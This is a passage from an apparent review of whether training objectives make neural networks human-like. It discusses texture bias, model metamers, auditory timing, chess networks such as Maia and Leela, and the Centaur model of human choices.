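Networks that learned all 1,000 categories were no closer to human visual cortex than networks that learned the eight handcrafted classes, and were further from people's similarity judgments. The contravariance principle holds that harder tasks have fewer solutions, so one might expect the 1,000-class networks to be the most human-like. The handcrafted and WordNet labels were made by merging the 1,000 categories, and learning the full set is at least as hard as learning any merged set, because a network that can name the category can look up the merged class in a list. Mehta and Bonner conclude that the objectives needed for brain-like representations may be much simpler than earlier work proposed.

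This does not contradict the theorems, since they cover only networks that solve the same task, and brains may have learned from a different one. The theory measures a task's difficulty by how many nonlinear units it requires, and the number of classes is a poor guide to that. Each pixel-based split only compares a weighted sum of pixel values with a threshold, so a network needs very few nonlinear units for it, while separating natural from manufactured objects across a million varied photographs presumably takes far more. The networks trained on the pixel-based splits matched the brain worst.

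These results all fit the reading that a task has to be hard enough to require recognising objects, but past that point finer labels add little and can pull a network away from the broad groups people use. If so, making a task harder does not reliably make a network more human-like.

### Texture and shape

Changing the photographs while keeping the labels can also alter a network's strategy. The best-known case is texture bias, now a standard example of how networks differ from people. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made 1,280 cue-conflict images, such as a cat covered in elephant skin, using style transfer, which applies the surface pattern of one image to another. People and networks sorted the images into 16 categories. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time. ResNet-50,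 a widely used convolutional network, chose it 22.1% of the time, and three other networks ranged from 17.2% to 42.9%.

Networks could do well on ImageNet without relying on shape. A version of ResNet-50 that could only use patches 9 pixels square, too small to show most outlines, included the correct label in its top five guesses for 70% of ordinary photographs. Geirhos and colleagues repainted every training photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, which kept the shapes but made texture uninformative about the label. On the repainted images, the small-patch network's score was only 10%. An ordinary ResNet-50 trained on them chose the shape in 81% of cue-conflict decisions, compared with 22% for one trained on the original photographs. The architecture and labels were the same, so the change in strategy came from the images.

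Later studies have questioned what the test measures. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) points out that the score is a ratio. A network that identifies 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same shape score, 80%, as one that identifies 80% and 20%. When convolutional networks could choose among all 1,000 labels for the original images, their first choice matched the shape 4% of the time and the texture 21% of the time, so the usual score ignores most of their answers. The conflict between shape and texture is also uneven, because style transfer applies the texture to the background as well as the object. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that removing the background texture raised the shape scores of ordinary networks about as much as training on repainted images did.

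A network can also favor texture when texture and shape conflict without depending on texture in ordinary photographs. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) notes that a network whose answers follow texture may still contain information about shape. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) measured dependence directly by removing one cue at a time and recording how much of their original accuracy networks and people kept. A ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80% when they smoothed away the texture. It kept 28% when they cut the images into a 6 × 6 grid and shuffled the tiles, which destroys local shapes such as an ear or a wheel, while people kept 76%.

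Burgert and colleagues conclude that these networks rely mainly on local shape. The title of their paper somewhat overstates the evidence, because by their own measures the smoothing removed only about half of the texture. Their result about training is better supported. A ResNet-50 trained with a modern recipe, which includes more varied image alterations and a longer schedule, kept 62% of its accuracy on the shuffled tiles.

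*Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) compares networks trained on different mixtures of two objectives, one that rewards correct labels and one that rewards modelling what images look like. Networks trained with more of the second objective relied more on shape. The network trained only on the second objective gave erratic answers because its labelling layer still had its random starting weights.

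In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) report that typical networks still scored between 0.2 and 0.4 on the original test, against about 0.96 for adults and 0.90 for four-year-olds. They closed most of this gap by keeping the objective of naming the object but changing the training images to imitate how eyesight develops. Training began with blurred, low-contrast, washed-out images like those a newborn sees, and the images sharpened until they matched the vision of a 25-year-old.

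On a set of 1.5 million photographs, a ResNet-50 trained this way scored 0.90, compared with 0.34 for the control. A version tuned for accuracy scored 0.70 and labelled 65.0% of photographs correctly, compared with 63.0% for the control. The gradual change in contrast mattered most. On its own it gave a score of 0.73, while the change in blur gave 0.41. Presenting the same stages in random order weakened the effect.

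Models that combine vision with language appear to favour shape over texture without such training. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) found that asking them to identify the texture shifted their answers only partly. They have done less well at finding abstract shapes formed by the layout of a scene. Lu and colleagues found that GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, both since replaced by newer models, correctly identified such shapes in 15% and 21% of images, compared with 36% for the most shape-biased version of the developmental ResNet-50.

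### Faces and objects

The human brain has regions that respond mainly to faces, and researchers debate whether this specialisation is built in or results from the tasks that vision has to perform. Katharina Dobs and colleagues tested the second possibility in 2022 by training networks to recognise faces, objects or both. Networks trained on one task did poorly at the other. Those trained on both developed largely separate internal systems for faces and objects, although nothing in their architecture required it. Training can therefore produce the division without a built-in one, but the study does not show that the brain's division arose this way. Training a network to recognise faces also requires photographs of faces, so the training data changed along with the objective.

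Combining the tasks may also explain why people often see faces in things such as sockets and clouds, an error called face pareidolia. Gupta and Dobs (2025), in *Human-like face pareidolia emerges in deep neural networks*, trained networks on combinations of identifying faces, detecting faces, categorising objects and detecting objects. They compared the networks with human behaviour and magnetic recordings of brain activity. Networks whose training included categorising objects represented these illusory faces more like people do. If the same holds for people, the illusion is a by-product of having to recognise both faces and other objects.

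### What hearing tasks require

Researchers studying hearing have varied the information a network receives as well as its task. Nerve fibres in the ear tend to fire at a particular point in a sound wave's cycle, which is called phase locking. In other mammals, phase locking occurs at frequencies up to 3,000 to 5,000 cycles per second (Hz). Researchers cannot experimentally alter it in living people, so it has been hard to find out which hearing abilities depend on it.

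Saddler and McDermott (2024), in *Models optimized for real-world tasks*, altered phase locking in simulation. They fed networks the simulated activity of 32,000 nerve fibres per ear and trained them on one of three tasks: locating a sound, recognising a voice or recognising a word. For each task, they trained separate networks with phase locking that began to fade at 3,000, 1,000, 320 or 50 Hz, using ten architectures for each of these frequencies. They then ran the networks through simulated listening experiments and correlated the results with those of human listeners. None of the networks had been trained on human responses.

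| Task | Effect of lowering the limit from 3,000 to 50 Hz | Limits with the most human-like behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Locating a sound | Average error grew by 6.4 degrees | 1,000 Hz |
| Recognising a voice | Accuracy fell by 10.5% | 320, 1,000 and 3,000 Hz, about equally |
| Recognising a word | Accuracy fell by 2.1% | 320, 1,000 and 3,000 Hz, about equally |

Timing information above 1,000 Hz did not make the networks more accurate at locating sounds, and their behaviour was most human-like when timing was limited to that frequency. This may explain why people seem not to use finer timing for the task, even though the ear probably supplies it. Word recognition is harder to explain in this way, because removing almost all the fine timing barely reduced the networks' accuracy but made them noticeably less human-like.

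Comparisons within each task are well controlled because only the timing information changed. Comparisons between tasks are less well controlled because Saddler and McDermott used the architectures that had performed best on each task. The evidence is also purely behavioural.

### Images and sounds that only the network recognises

A system that recognises objects has to ignore some differences, such as a change in lighting. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) tested whether networks ignore the same differences that people do. Suppose a unit adds the brightness of two pixels. It outputs 8 whether the values are 3 and 5 or 1 and 7, so later stages that receive only this sum cannot tell the two images apart.

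Feather and colleagues looked for pairs of different inputs that a whole network treats as nearly the same. They recorded the activity that a natural image produced at one stage of the network. Then, keeping the network's weights fixed, they started from random noise and repeatedly adjusted its pixels until it produced almost the same activity at that stage. Every later stage also responds almost identically, and the network gives the new image the same label. They call the new image a model metamer, after the metamers of colour vision, physically different lights that look the same to people. If people ignored everything the network ignores, they would recognise the metamer as the same kind of object.

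Feather and colleagues tested ten vision networks using metamers, which are images synthesised to produce the same responses at a given network stage as a natural image. For all ten networks, people's recognition fell as the metamers came from later stages, until it was close to chance. Many of the late metamers looked like noise. Two speech networks gave the same result when listeners had to identify a word, as did four self-supervised vision networks, which had learned without labels to respond similarly to altered versions of the same photograph. Training on repainted photographs makes networks rely more on shape, but it left the metamers just as unrecognisable, so a network can become more human-like on one test without doing so on another.

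Adversarial training made the networks' metamers significantly easier for people to recognise. At each step, the training program finds a tiny change to the image that pushes the network towards a wrong label, then trains the network to give the right label anyway. Training with random changes of the same size gave no such benefit. Late-stage metamers were still harder to recognise than natural images in every network. It is unclear why adversarial training works. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, those that better resisted adversarial changes did not have significantly more recognisable metamers.

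Other networks usually failed to recognise metamers from a standard network's late layers too, and their success rates closely predicted people's. This suggests that much of what a network ignores is particular to that network and not required by its task. Training on ordinary photographs does not fully determine how a network responds to noise-like images, and adversarial training appears to remove some of these peculiarities.

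People might have peculiarities of their own, but researchers cannot make metamers for a person, because that would require access to the brain's responses at each stage. Feather and colleagues answer that changes to training and architecture reduced the effect in networks, so a system can recognise things and still avoid it. Passing the test would prove little, because a system that copied its input without processing it would also pass, since its only metamers would be the original images.

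### The same picture from two kinds of search

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) studies networks small enough to check on every possible input, which nobody can do for most networks. Each network takes a pixel's position and outputs its colour, so running it on every position draws a picture that is a complete record of what the network does.

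Some of these networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A visitor saw 15 pictures and picked one or more as parents, and the program made the next generation by randomly changing the parents' networks. People had no target and followed whatever looked interesting. One line of descent produced a picture of a skull. Kumar and colleagues rearranged the skull's network into regular layers without changing what it computed. They then gave a copy of this layered network new random weights and trained it by gradient descent to reproduce the skull. The two pictures look identical, so no cue-conflict test could tell the networks apart.

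The two networks differ greatly inside. Each unit's activity across all positions can be drawn as a picture. In the Picbreeder network, left–right symmetry appears in the early layers, and distinct units correspond to features such as the eyes and the mouth. The trained network's units form a disorderly patchwork, with no symmetry until the final layer. When Kumar and colleagues varied single weights, some in the Picbreeder network changed the height of the mouth or made the skull wink, while those in the trained network distorted the picture in meaningless ways. The contrast held when they varied many weights at once in random directions, so it does not depend on looking at units one by one.

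Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organisation a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because separate parts of the network compute what one part could have computed once, such as the two halves of a symmetric face. It is entangled because features that should be independent change together. They hypothesise that training towards a fixed objective tends to produce these representations, including in large models, and that these representations make it harder for a network to generalise and keep learning.

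The evidence on large models is thin. In one example, GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials but got the same sum wrong in all three when the objects were chickens, ducks and geese. One would expect this result if GPT-3 used different procedures for different objects, but six trials on a model from 2020 cannot establish that it did.

Even for the skull, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the goal, because the learning procedure also differed. Gradient training adjusted all the weights of a fixed network towards a target. Picbreeder started with small networks and added units and links over many generations, so later features could build on existing symmetry. Visitors' choices may also have favoured orderly networks, since a skull whose offspring are recognisable variations gives them more to choose from than one whose offspring no longer resemble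 it.

Kumar and colleagues say that gradient training may not be the only cause of fractured representations, and they expect evolution towards a single fixed target to produce them as well. Separating the effect of gradient training from that of a fixed target would require testing both evolution with a fixed target and gradient training without one, and no established method exists for the second.

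## Chess networks trained to win or to predict human moves

Chess lets researchers train similar networks towards different goals and compare each network's moves with those people played in the same positions. By 2020, players on the free website Lichess had played more than a billion games, and the site publishes the moves, the clock times and both players' ratings. A player rated 200 points above an opponent wins about 75% of the time, so researchers can measure a system's strength by its rating. They measure its likeness to people by move-matching accuracy, the share of positions in which its first choice is the move the person made.

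### Three training signals

AlphaZero, which the AI company DeepMind introduced in 2017, learns by playing against itself. As Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) explain in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, its network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move, $\mathbf{p}$, and an expected result, $v$. A search then plays out possible continuations, visiting most often the moves that the network rates highly or that lead to good positions. AlphaZero chooses its move according to each move's share of the visits, $\boldsymbol{\pi}$. When the game ends, its result $z$ is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, and training adjusts the weights $\theta$ to reduce

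$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term penalises a wrong forecast of the result. The second penalises move probabilities that differ from the search's shares, and the third keeps the weights small. Suppose the network gives a sacrifice a probability of 10%, but the search finds that the move wins and spends 75% of its visits on it. Training then raises the network's probability for that move, which also improves the next search. The process uses no human games. Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is an open-source version of the same method.

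A network can also learn from an existing engine. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) took the positions from 10 million games that people played on Lichess and had Stockfish, a leading chess engine, estimate the chance of winning after every legal move. They trained a transformer with 270 million weights to predict these 15.3 billion estimates. It plays the move it predicts to be best, without any search, and reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people.

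Maia, the third kind of system, learns to assign high probability to the move a person played. If most players at a given skill level overlook a winning sacrifice and capture a pawn instead, Maia should learn to capture the pawn.

| System | Target in training | Source of positions | Search when playing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, Leela | Shares of search visits; result of the game | Self-play | Yes |
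| Searchless transformer | Stockfish's estimates of winning chances | Human games | No |
| Maia | The person's move; result of the game | Human games | No |

### The 2020 Maia study

McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, trained nine Maia networks on 12 million games each, one network for each 100-point rating band from 1100 to 1900. For each band they also made a test set of about 500,000 positions from 10,000 other games. They left out the fastest kinds of game, each side's first five moves (which players often know by heart) and moves made with less than 30 seconds on the clock.

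Maia matched between 46% and 53% of the human moves, depending on the network and the players' rating band. Stockfish matched 33% to 41%, and the best version of Leela matched 46%. Each Maia network was most accurate for players close to the rating band it was trained on, usually one band higher. Maia was almost always better than Leela at predicting bad mistakes.

A weakened chess engine may lose as often as a beginner does, but it makes different mistakes. Chess websites usually create easier opponents by limiting how many moves ahead an engine searches. McIlroy-Young and colleagues tested Stockfish at 15 search depths and found that every version predicted strong players' moves better than weak players' moves. The strongest versions, not the shallowest, gave the best predictions for players of almost any level. Leela can also be weakened by using copies saved earlier in its training, but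 these did not play like human beginners either. One such copy matched 40% of moves whether the players were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900.

*Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) reports that the Maia network trained on players rated around 1100 reached a rating of 1487 in fast games on Lichess. The network is stronger than those players, probably because it plays the move it predicts is most likely, which leaves out the mistakes that one player makes but most others at that level avoid.

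### Separating the goal from the data and the search

The comparison with Leela does not isolate the effect of the training target, because Maia learned from positions in human games and Leela from positions in its own games. They also differ in their use of search. Adding a small search to Maia lowered its accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points, which can be as large as the whole gap between the two systems. The study does not report how much search Leela used in the tests.

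Network design may matter too. The strongest Leela matched the 1900 Maia's move in 63% of positions but the deepest Stockfish's move in only 47%, even though Leela and Stockfish are both built to win. Leela and Maia share AlphaZero's network design, while Stockfish at the time evaluated positions using rules written by experts.

Go provides a closer comparison. *Learning to Play* (2026) recounts that DeepMind's AlphaGo first learned from databases of human games, while its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned from self-play. For its 2017 paper on AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind also trained the same network design on human games. That network predicted professionals' moves better, but the self-play version was beating it within a day. Because the architecture was the same, the difference came from the training, though the two networks trained on different positions as well as different targets.

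Shoresh and Loewenstein (2025), in *Modeling the Centaur*, removed two of the differences between Maia and Leela by running both without search and choosing a version of Leela about as strong as the 1900 Maia. Playing alone against a weakened Stockfish, Maia scored 0.40 points per game and Leela 0.35, with a win worth 1 and a draw 0.5. They then paired the two networks as a team, with a third program choosing between their moves when they disagreed. The team scored between 0.35 and 0.40 when the choice was random, 0.54 when the third program was a network trained to choose which partner to follow in each position, and 0.80 when it could simulate the rest of the game after each move.

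Maia and Leela must therefore make different mistakes, even when they are similarly strong and play without search. The experiment does not prove that their different training goals cause this, because two separately trained Maias or two separately trained Leelas might also compensate for each other's mistakes.

### Maia-2 and Maia-3

Nine separate networks, one for each rating band, can give inconsistent predictions about how people improve. They might predict that players in one band will find the right move, players in the next will blunder, and players in the band above that will find it again. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) replaced them with a single network that takes both players' ratings as inputs. As the rating rose, the network's probability for the correct move rose steadily in 27% of sampled positions, compared with 1% for the original Maias. Its average accuracy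 at predicting human moves across three skill groups was 53.3%, compared with 51.4% for the best single Maia and 44.5% for the best version of Leela.

Allie, the system in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024), predicts the next move in a game the way a language model predicts the next word in a text. According to the same paper, GPT-3.5, a general language model, also produces human-like moves when given a game in standard chess notation, though its developers apparently never set out to teach it chess.

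The most accurate of the Maia models comes from Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026). Their design, *Chessformer*, represents each of the 64 squares separately and learns how squares relate to one another in different kinds of position. Trained on human moves, it becomes Maia-3. They compared it with earlier models on 884,049 positions from fast games:

| Model (without search) | Weights | Human moves matched |
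|---|---|---|
| Maia (band closest to the player) | 92 million in total | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | 23 million | 52.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 175 billion | 53.7% |
| Allie | 355 million | 55.7% |
| Maia-3 | 79 million | 57.1% |

All these models learned from human games or human text, so differences of a few points between them need not come from different goals. A version of Maia-3 with 5 million weights still matched 55.4% of human moves. Accuracy rose substantially when the network also received the seven previous positions.

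Monroe and colleagues also trained the Chessformer design on search results from Leela's self-play games. The resulting network made the Leela engine more than 100 rating points stronger than an earlier network of similar size did. The same design can therefore learn either to win or to predict human moves, depending on its training. Comparing the two versions comes close to isolating the effect of the training target, but they trained on different positions, and the main results do not report how well the Leela version predicts human moves.

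### Time pressure and calculation

The Maia models receive no information about the clock, and their developers removed most hurried moves from the training data. In *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, Dziwniel and Lu (2026) trained two networks of the Maia-3 design on the same games, including hurried ones. Only one network received the time control, the players' remaining time and their recent pace. This information raised accuracy by 0.7 points overall and by 2.5 points when players had less than 5% of their starting time left.

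In those hurried positions, people blundered 11.6% of the time. The network with clock information blundered 11.4% of the time, and the network without it 9.5%. When Dziwniel and Lu kept the same boards but gave the first network the clock readings of an unhurried game, its rate fell to 9.0%, so the clock caused the difference, not the type of position. A larger network with clock information also beat Maia-3 under Maia-3's own test conditions, by 57.9% to 57.5%.

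Griffiths argues that human limits shape human strategies, which suggests that a good model of people needs information about those limits. But the network was never short of time. It learned from examples how people play under time pressure, so making the same blunders does not show that it arrives at them in the same way.

Search lowered the original Maia's accuracy, but it can help predict the moves of the strongest players. *Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) used Stockfish to evaluate the 16 moves that Maia-3 ranked as most likely, then trained another network to revise Maia-3's probabilities using those evaluations. In fast games by players rated above 3000, this raised accuracy from 60.1% to 66.1%. When the added network was trained on the same data without the evaluations, it was only slightly more accurate than Maia-3. The evaluations helped most when Maia-3's top-ranked move was a tactical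 mistake that the player had avoided.

Carlson's chess data included few Stockfish evaluations for players rated below 2800, so it is unclear whether search would help predict weaker players' moves. In Carlson's Go tests, search improved predictions for professionals by about 2%, on a measure based on the probability given to the move played, and made almost no difference for strong amateurs. The gain was similar for professional games from 2014–15 and from 2025, so it is unlikely to come from professionals memorising moves that engines recommend. Top players apparently avoid mistakes by calculating, which a network trained to recognise likely moves does not fully reproduce. These players do not necessarily search as Stockfish does.

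### Human concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero trained without human games, so anything human-like in its play must come from chess or from the way it learns. Silver and colleagues report that during training it discovered and often played each of the 12 most popular human openings.

In 2022, Thomas McGrath and colleagues used probes to look for human chess concepts in AlphaZero's internal activity at different layers and points in training. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, describes their finding that the concept of the bishop pair, the advantage of still having both bishops, was clearest in the middle to late layers and only very late in training. This is good evidence that a network can develop human concepts without imitating people. It is weaker evidence about strategy, since probes do not show that the network uses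 the concept. According to Tang and colleagues, AlphaZero also contains chess knowledge that people do not have but can learn.

### Look-ahead in Leela and what overrides it

Leela's network also seems to look ahead before any search begins. Erik Jenner and colleagues found evidence of this in 2024 using puzzles with one clearly best line of play, consisting of the player's move, the opponent's reply and the player's next move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) summarise and build on this evidence in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*.

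Jenner and colleagues used activation patching, copying the network's activity from a run on a slightly altered board into a run on the original, one square at a time. Activity at the square where the third move would land had an unusually large influence on the choice of the first move, as did a single connection that carries information from that square to the one where the first move lands. Probes could also predict the third move from the network's activity. The network therefore uses information about future moves, although this evidence covers only puzzles it solves and a few moves of look-ahead.

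Sandmann and colleagues then looked at puzzles the network gets wrong. They read off the move it would choose if its processing stopped after each layer, and found many "forgotten puzzles", in which a middle layer preferred the winning move but the final output did not. Some required only a checkmate in two moves. Look-ahead still worked in forgotten puzzles. The third move had the same kind of influence as before, and probes could identify it up to 79% of the time, compared with 90% in solved puzzles.

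Something else was overriding the result. Most of the correct moves in forgotten puzzles were checks or captures, and 87% of the winning lines involved a sacrifice, but in 68% of cases the network chose a quiet move instead. Its later layers increasingly favoured moves that kept its own king safe and reduced the opponent's threats. When Sandmann and colleagues altered a late layer's activity to give less weight to the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. With the same change, it solved about a third of the puzzles in a general set that no layer had solved before. The change must therefore do more than remove the override, so it is less precise evidence of the cause.

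The training objective did not reward these mistakes. Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that generates Leela's training targets on the forgotten puzzles, and on average it gave 93.1% of its visits to the correct move. Cautious play presumably scores well in most self-play positions, and such sacrifices are rare. The network appears to have learned both look-ahead and a preference for safety from the same objective, and in unusual positions the preference can override the look-ahead.

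### What Chess960 reveals

Chess960 is a chess variant that shuffles the back-row pieces at the start, so memorised openings no longer help. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) used it to test the 270-million-weight searchless transformer in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*. They state that the model's play drops from grandmaster strength to nearer amateur level in Chess960, though their experiments measure concepts, not playing strength.

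Probes trained to detect six concepts, such as control of the centre, in ordinary chess positions were less accurate on 240 Chess960 positions that experts had labelled. Accuracy fell by between 1.5 and 12 percentage points for every concept and type of probe. (The paper's summary gives a larger range, 10–20%.) For knight outposts, squares where a knight is hard to drive away, one type of probe fell from 83.6% to 72.4%. Accuracy also fell with depth, from about 70–85% in early layers to 50–65% by layer 15.

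Lomasov and colleagues' results do not establish their conclusions that the network relies on memorised patterns and that its deeper layers become "alien". A probe trained on ordinary positions may fail on Chess960 because the network encodes the same concept somewhat differently there. Later layers may hold less information about general concepts because they are closer to the output, which in this network is an estimate for one particular move. Relying on familiar patterns would not make the network unlike people, since in the research on human expertise that Carlson reviews, much of a master's advantage comes from recognising which moves are worth considering.

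### Skill and depth in Maia-3

Maia-3 takes the player's rating as an input, so the same network can imitate a beginner or an expert without any change to its weights. Litman used this to ask whether it computes its moves differently at different ratings. The version Litman studied has eight layers, numbered 0 to 7, each with 16 attention heads, components that pass information between squares. Litman switched off each of the 128 heads in turn and measured how much the network's score for a given move changed. If $m_\ell$ is the total change from switching off the heads in layer $\ell$ one by one, the average depth of the computation is

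$$\text{depth} = \frac{\sum_\ell \ell\, m_\ell}{\sum_\ell m_\ell}$$

Suppose layer 2 contributes 6 units and layer 6 contributes 2. The average depth is (2 × 6 + 6 × 2) / 8 = 3. If layer 6's contribution grows to 6 units while layer 2's stays the same, the average depth rises to 4.

Litman found a similar shift in Maia-3 as the rating input rose from 700 to 2500. For forks that attack the king and queen at once, the average depth rose by 0.88 layers when the forking piece was a knight and by 0.52 to 0.55 layers when it was another piece. One head in layer 2 contributed about the same amount throughout, while two heads in layers 5 and 7 contributed four to eight times as much to knight forks at the highest rating as at the lowest. The layer 5 head seemed to follow the knight's pattern of movement. Depth also increased for quiet moves, and even for blunders that became less likely as the rating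 rose, so the network's growing confidence in good moves cannot explain the shift.

Litman notes a parallel with people, who plan further ahead as they gain expertise. However, using a deeper layer does not mean planning further ahead. If it did, the shift should be larger for puzzles that need more look-ahead, and Litman found no clear difference between puzzles with checkmate in one, two or three moves. The result does show that a single network, trained only to predict human moves, relies on different internal parts depending on whose moves it is predicting. Records of beginners' and experts' moves cannot settle whether the players themselves differ in a corresponding way.

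## Networks trained directly on human responses

Maia learned from the chess moves people played. Researchers have also trained networks on many other human responses, from the parts of a picture that people find informative to the buttons they press in psychology experiments. A network trained this way should give human-looking responses because it is trained to match human ones, but researchers need further tests to find out whether it uses a human strategy to produce them.

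### Looking where people look

Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022), in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, compared the parts of a picture that people and 84 image networks rely on. Most of the human data came from a game called ClickMe, in which a player marks the parts that matter most for recognising the object. Averaging the players' marks gives a map of each region's importance. For the networks, they calculated how strongly a small change to each pixel would alter the output. They correlated the human and network maps and divided the result by 0.66, the average correlation between maps from two halves of the players. A score of 100% therefore means a network agrees with people as well as people agree with one another.

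No network scored above 38% for agreement with people. Half did no better than a control that gave the average human map for every picture, which mostly marks the centre. People tended to mark animals' faces and the useful parts of tools, while networks relied more on the background. The most accurate network labelled 85.8% of ImageNet photographs correctly but scored 22% for agreement, about the same as a network with 63% accuracy.

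Fel and colleagues then added a term to the training objective, which they call the neural harmonizer:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_1 \sum_i \left\lVert [z(P_i(g))]^+ - [z(P_i(\phi))]^+ \right\rVert_2 + \mathcal{L}_{\text{label}} + \lambda_2 \lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

Here $g$ is the network's map and $\phi$ is the human one. $P_i$ produces increasingly coarse versions of each map, $z$ rescales a map to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the plus sign sets below-average regions to zero. The other two terms penalise wrong labels and large weights.

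Suppose the human map gives the four quarters of a picture the values 1, 1, 1 and 5. Rescaling these values and setting the negative results to zero gives 0, 0, 0 and 1.73. A network with the values 10, 10, 10 and 50 ends up with the same numbers, so it receives no penalty. A network with the values 5, 1, 1 and 1 has its 1.73 in the wrong quarter and receives a penalty of about 2.4.

With this term, a vision transformer's agreement with people rose from 28.7% to 72.6% on photographs held back from training, and its accuracy rose by 4%. Agreement also rose in the three other networks that Fel and colleagues trained, though one barely gained accuracy.

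Since the new term rewards agreement between maps, a better test is one that the training did not reward. Fel and colleagues gave 199 people 550 milliseconds to decide whether a picture contained an animal, with between 1% and 100% of its important pixels visible. As more pixels appeared, the harmonized networks' accuracy rose in a more human-like way than that of ordinary networks. The term therefore changed how the networks used the image as well as which parts they relied on. Even so, a network and a person could both rely on the same dog's face and compute different things from it.

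### Training on similarity judgments

In 2025, Lukas Muttenthaler and colleagues trained vision networks on people's judgments of which of three pictures is the odd one out. Because people can supply only a small fraction of the judgments a large network needs, the researchers used human judgments to adjust the representations of one pretrained network, used that network to generate judgments for a much larger set of pictures, and trained other networks on those judgments. These networks agreed with people more closely on both broad distinctions, such as between animals and vehicles, and finer ones within a category. They also tended to learn new categories better from a few examples.

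Most of the training judgments came from a network that imitated people, so any errors it made could pass to the networks trained on those judgments. Networks can also learn human-like similarities without human judgments as targets. Mehta and Bonner's networks moved closer to people's odd-one-out choices after learning just eight broad classes. Dujmović and colleagues also showed that two systems can agree on which items are similar while processing them by different functions.

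### Centaur

The best-known model of this kind is Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) introduced in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They started from Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B and trained it further on Psych-101, a collection of 160 psychology experiments in which about 60,000 people made 10.7 million choices. They rewrote each participant's session as text, including the instructions, what the person saw and chose, and what happened next. They trained the model to predict only the person's responses, not the rest of the text.

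The team left Llama's own weights unchanged and added a small number of new ones, a method called low-rank adaptation. In each adapted layer, the output for input $X$ becomes

$$Y = XW + \alpha X L_1 L_2$$

where $W$ holds the original weights, $L_1$ and $L_2$ hold the new ones, and $\alpha$ sets how much the new ones count. If a layer has 8,000 inputs and 8,000 outputs, $W$ holds 64 million weights. $L_1$ reduces the input to eight numbers and $L_2$ expands those into 8,000 outputs, so together they hold only 128,000. In total, the new weights amounted to 0.15% of Llama's.

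Binz and colleagues measured fit by the negative log-likelihood, the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability a model gave to the response a person made. Lower values are better. They trained on 90% of the participants and tested on the rest, then tried experiments that were not in the training data:

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in known experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
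| Known task with a new story (magic carpets instead of spaceships) | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Choice among three options instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning, a domain absent from training | 1.65 | 1.92 | None |

On new participants, Centaur's score corresponds to a typical probability of 64% for the person's actual choice, compared with 56% for Llama and 57% for the cognitive models. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the cognitive models because researchers usually fit them to each person separately. Here, each model used the same parameters for everyone, while Centaur could adapt to each person from the earlier choices in the transcript.

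Binz and colleagues also tested whether Centaur's internal activity had become more like the brain's. They used weighted sums of each model's activity to predict functional MRI scans of 94 people doing a two-stage choice task, and Centaur's predicted them better than Llama's. The evidence from a second task was much weaker. For five people reading sentences, the correlation with brain activity improved by 0.007 when pooled over layers (95% confidence interval 0.0002 to 0.013), and no single layer showed a significant gain.

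Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, object that a model's activity can predict brain activity without the two sharing a procedure, because both depend on the same stimuli and responses. They report that models without Centaur's training can also agree closely with brain scans. They also found that some other language models, given a description of the two-stage task, predicted people's choices about as well as Centaur. That result covers only 300 decisions, and they estimated probabilities by asking each model the same question 150 times on a setting that makes it nearly always give its most probable answer, so the counts are a poor measure of the probabilities it assigns.

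### Removing the task from the text

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested whether Centaur needs information about the task to predict people's behaviour. They took the four tasks on which it predicted people best and altered the text. Centaur still beat the specialised cognitive models on all four tasks when they deleted the instructions, and also when they replaced them with instructions to output the letter J every time. When they left only the sequence of choices, it still beat those models on two.

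They conclude that Centaur does not truly understand the instructions and relies on statistical cues, such as people's tendency to repeat or alternate responses. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, by Xie and Zhu, reaches a similar conclusion and reports that on some other tasks Centaur does worse than the cognitive models when the earlier choices are missing.

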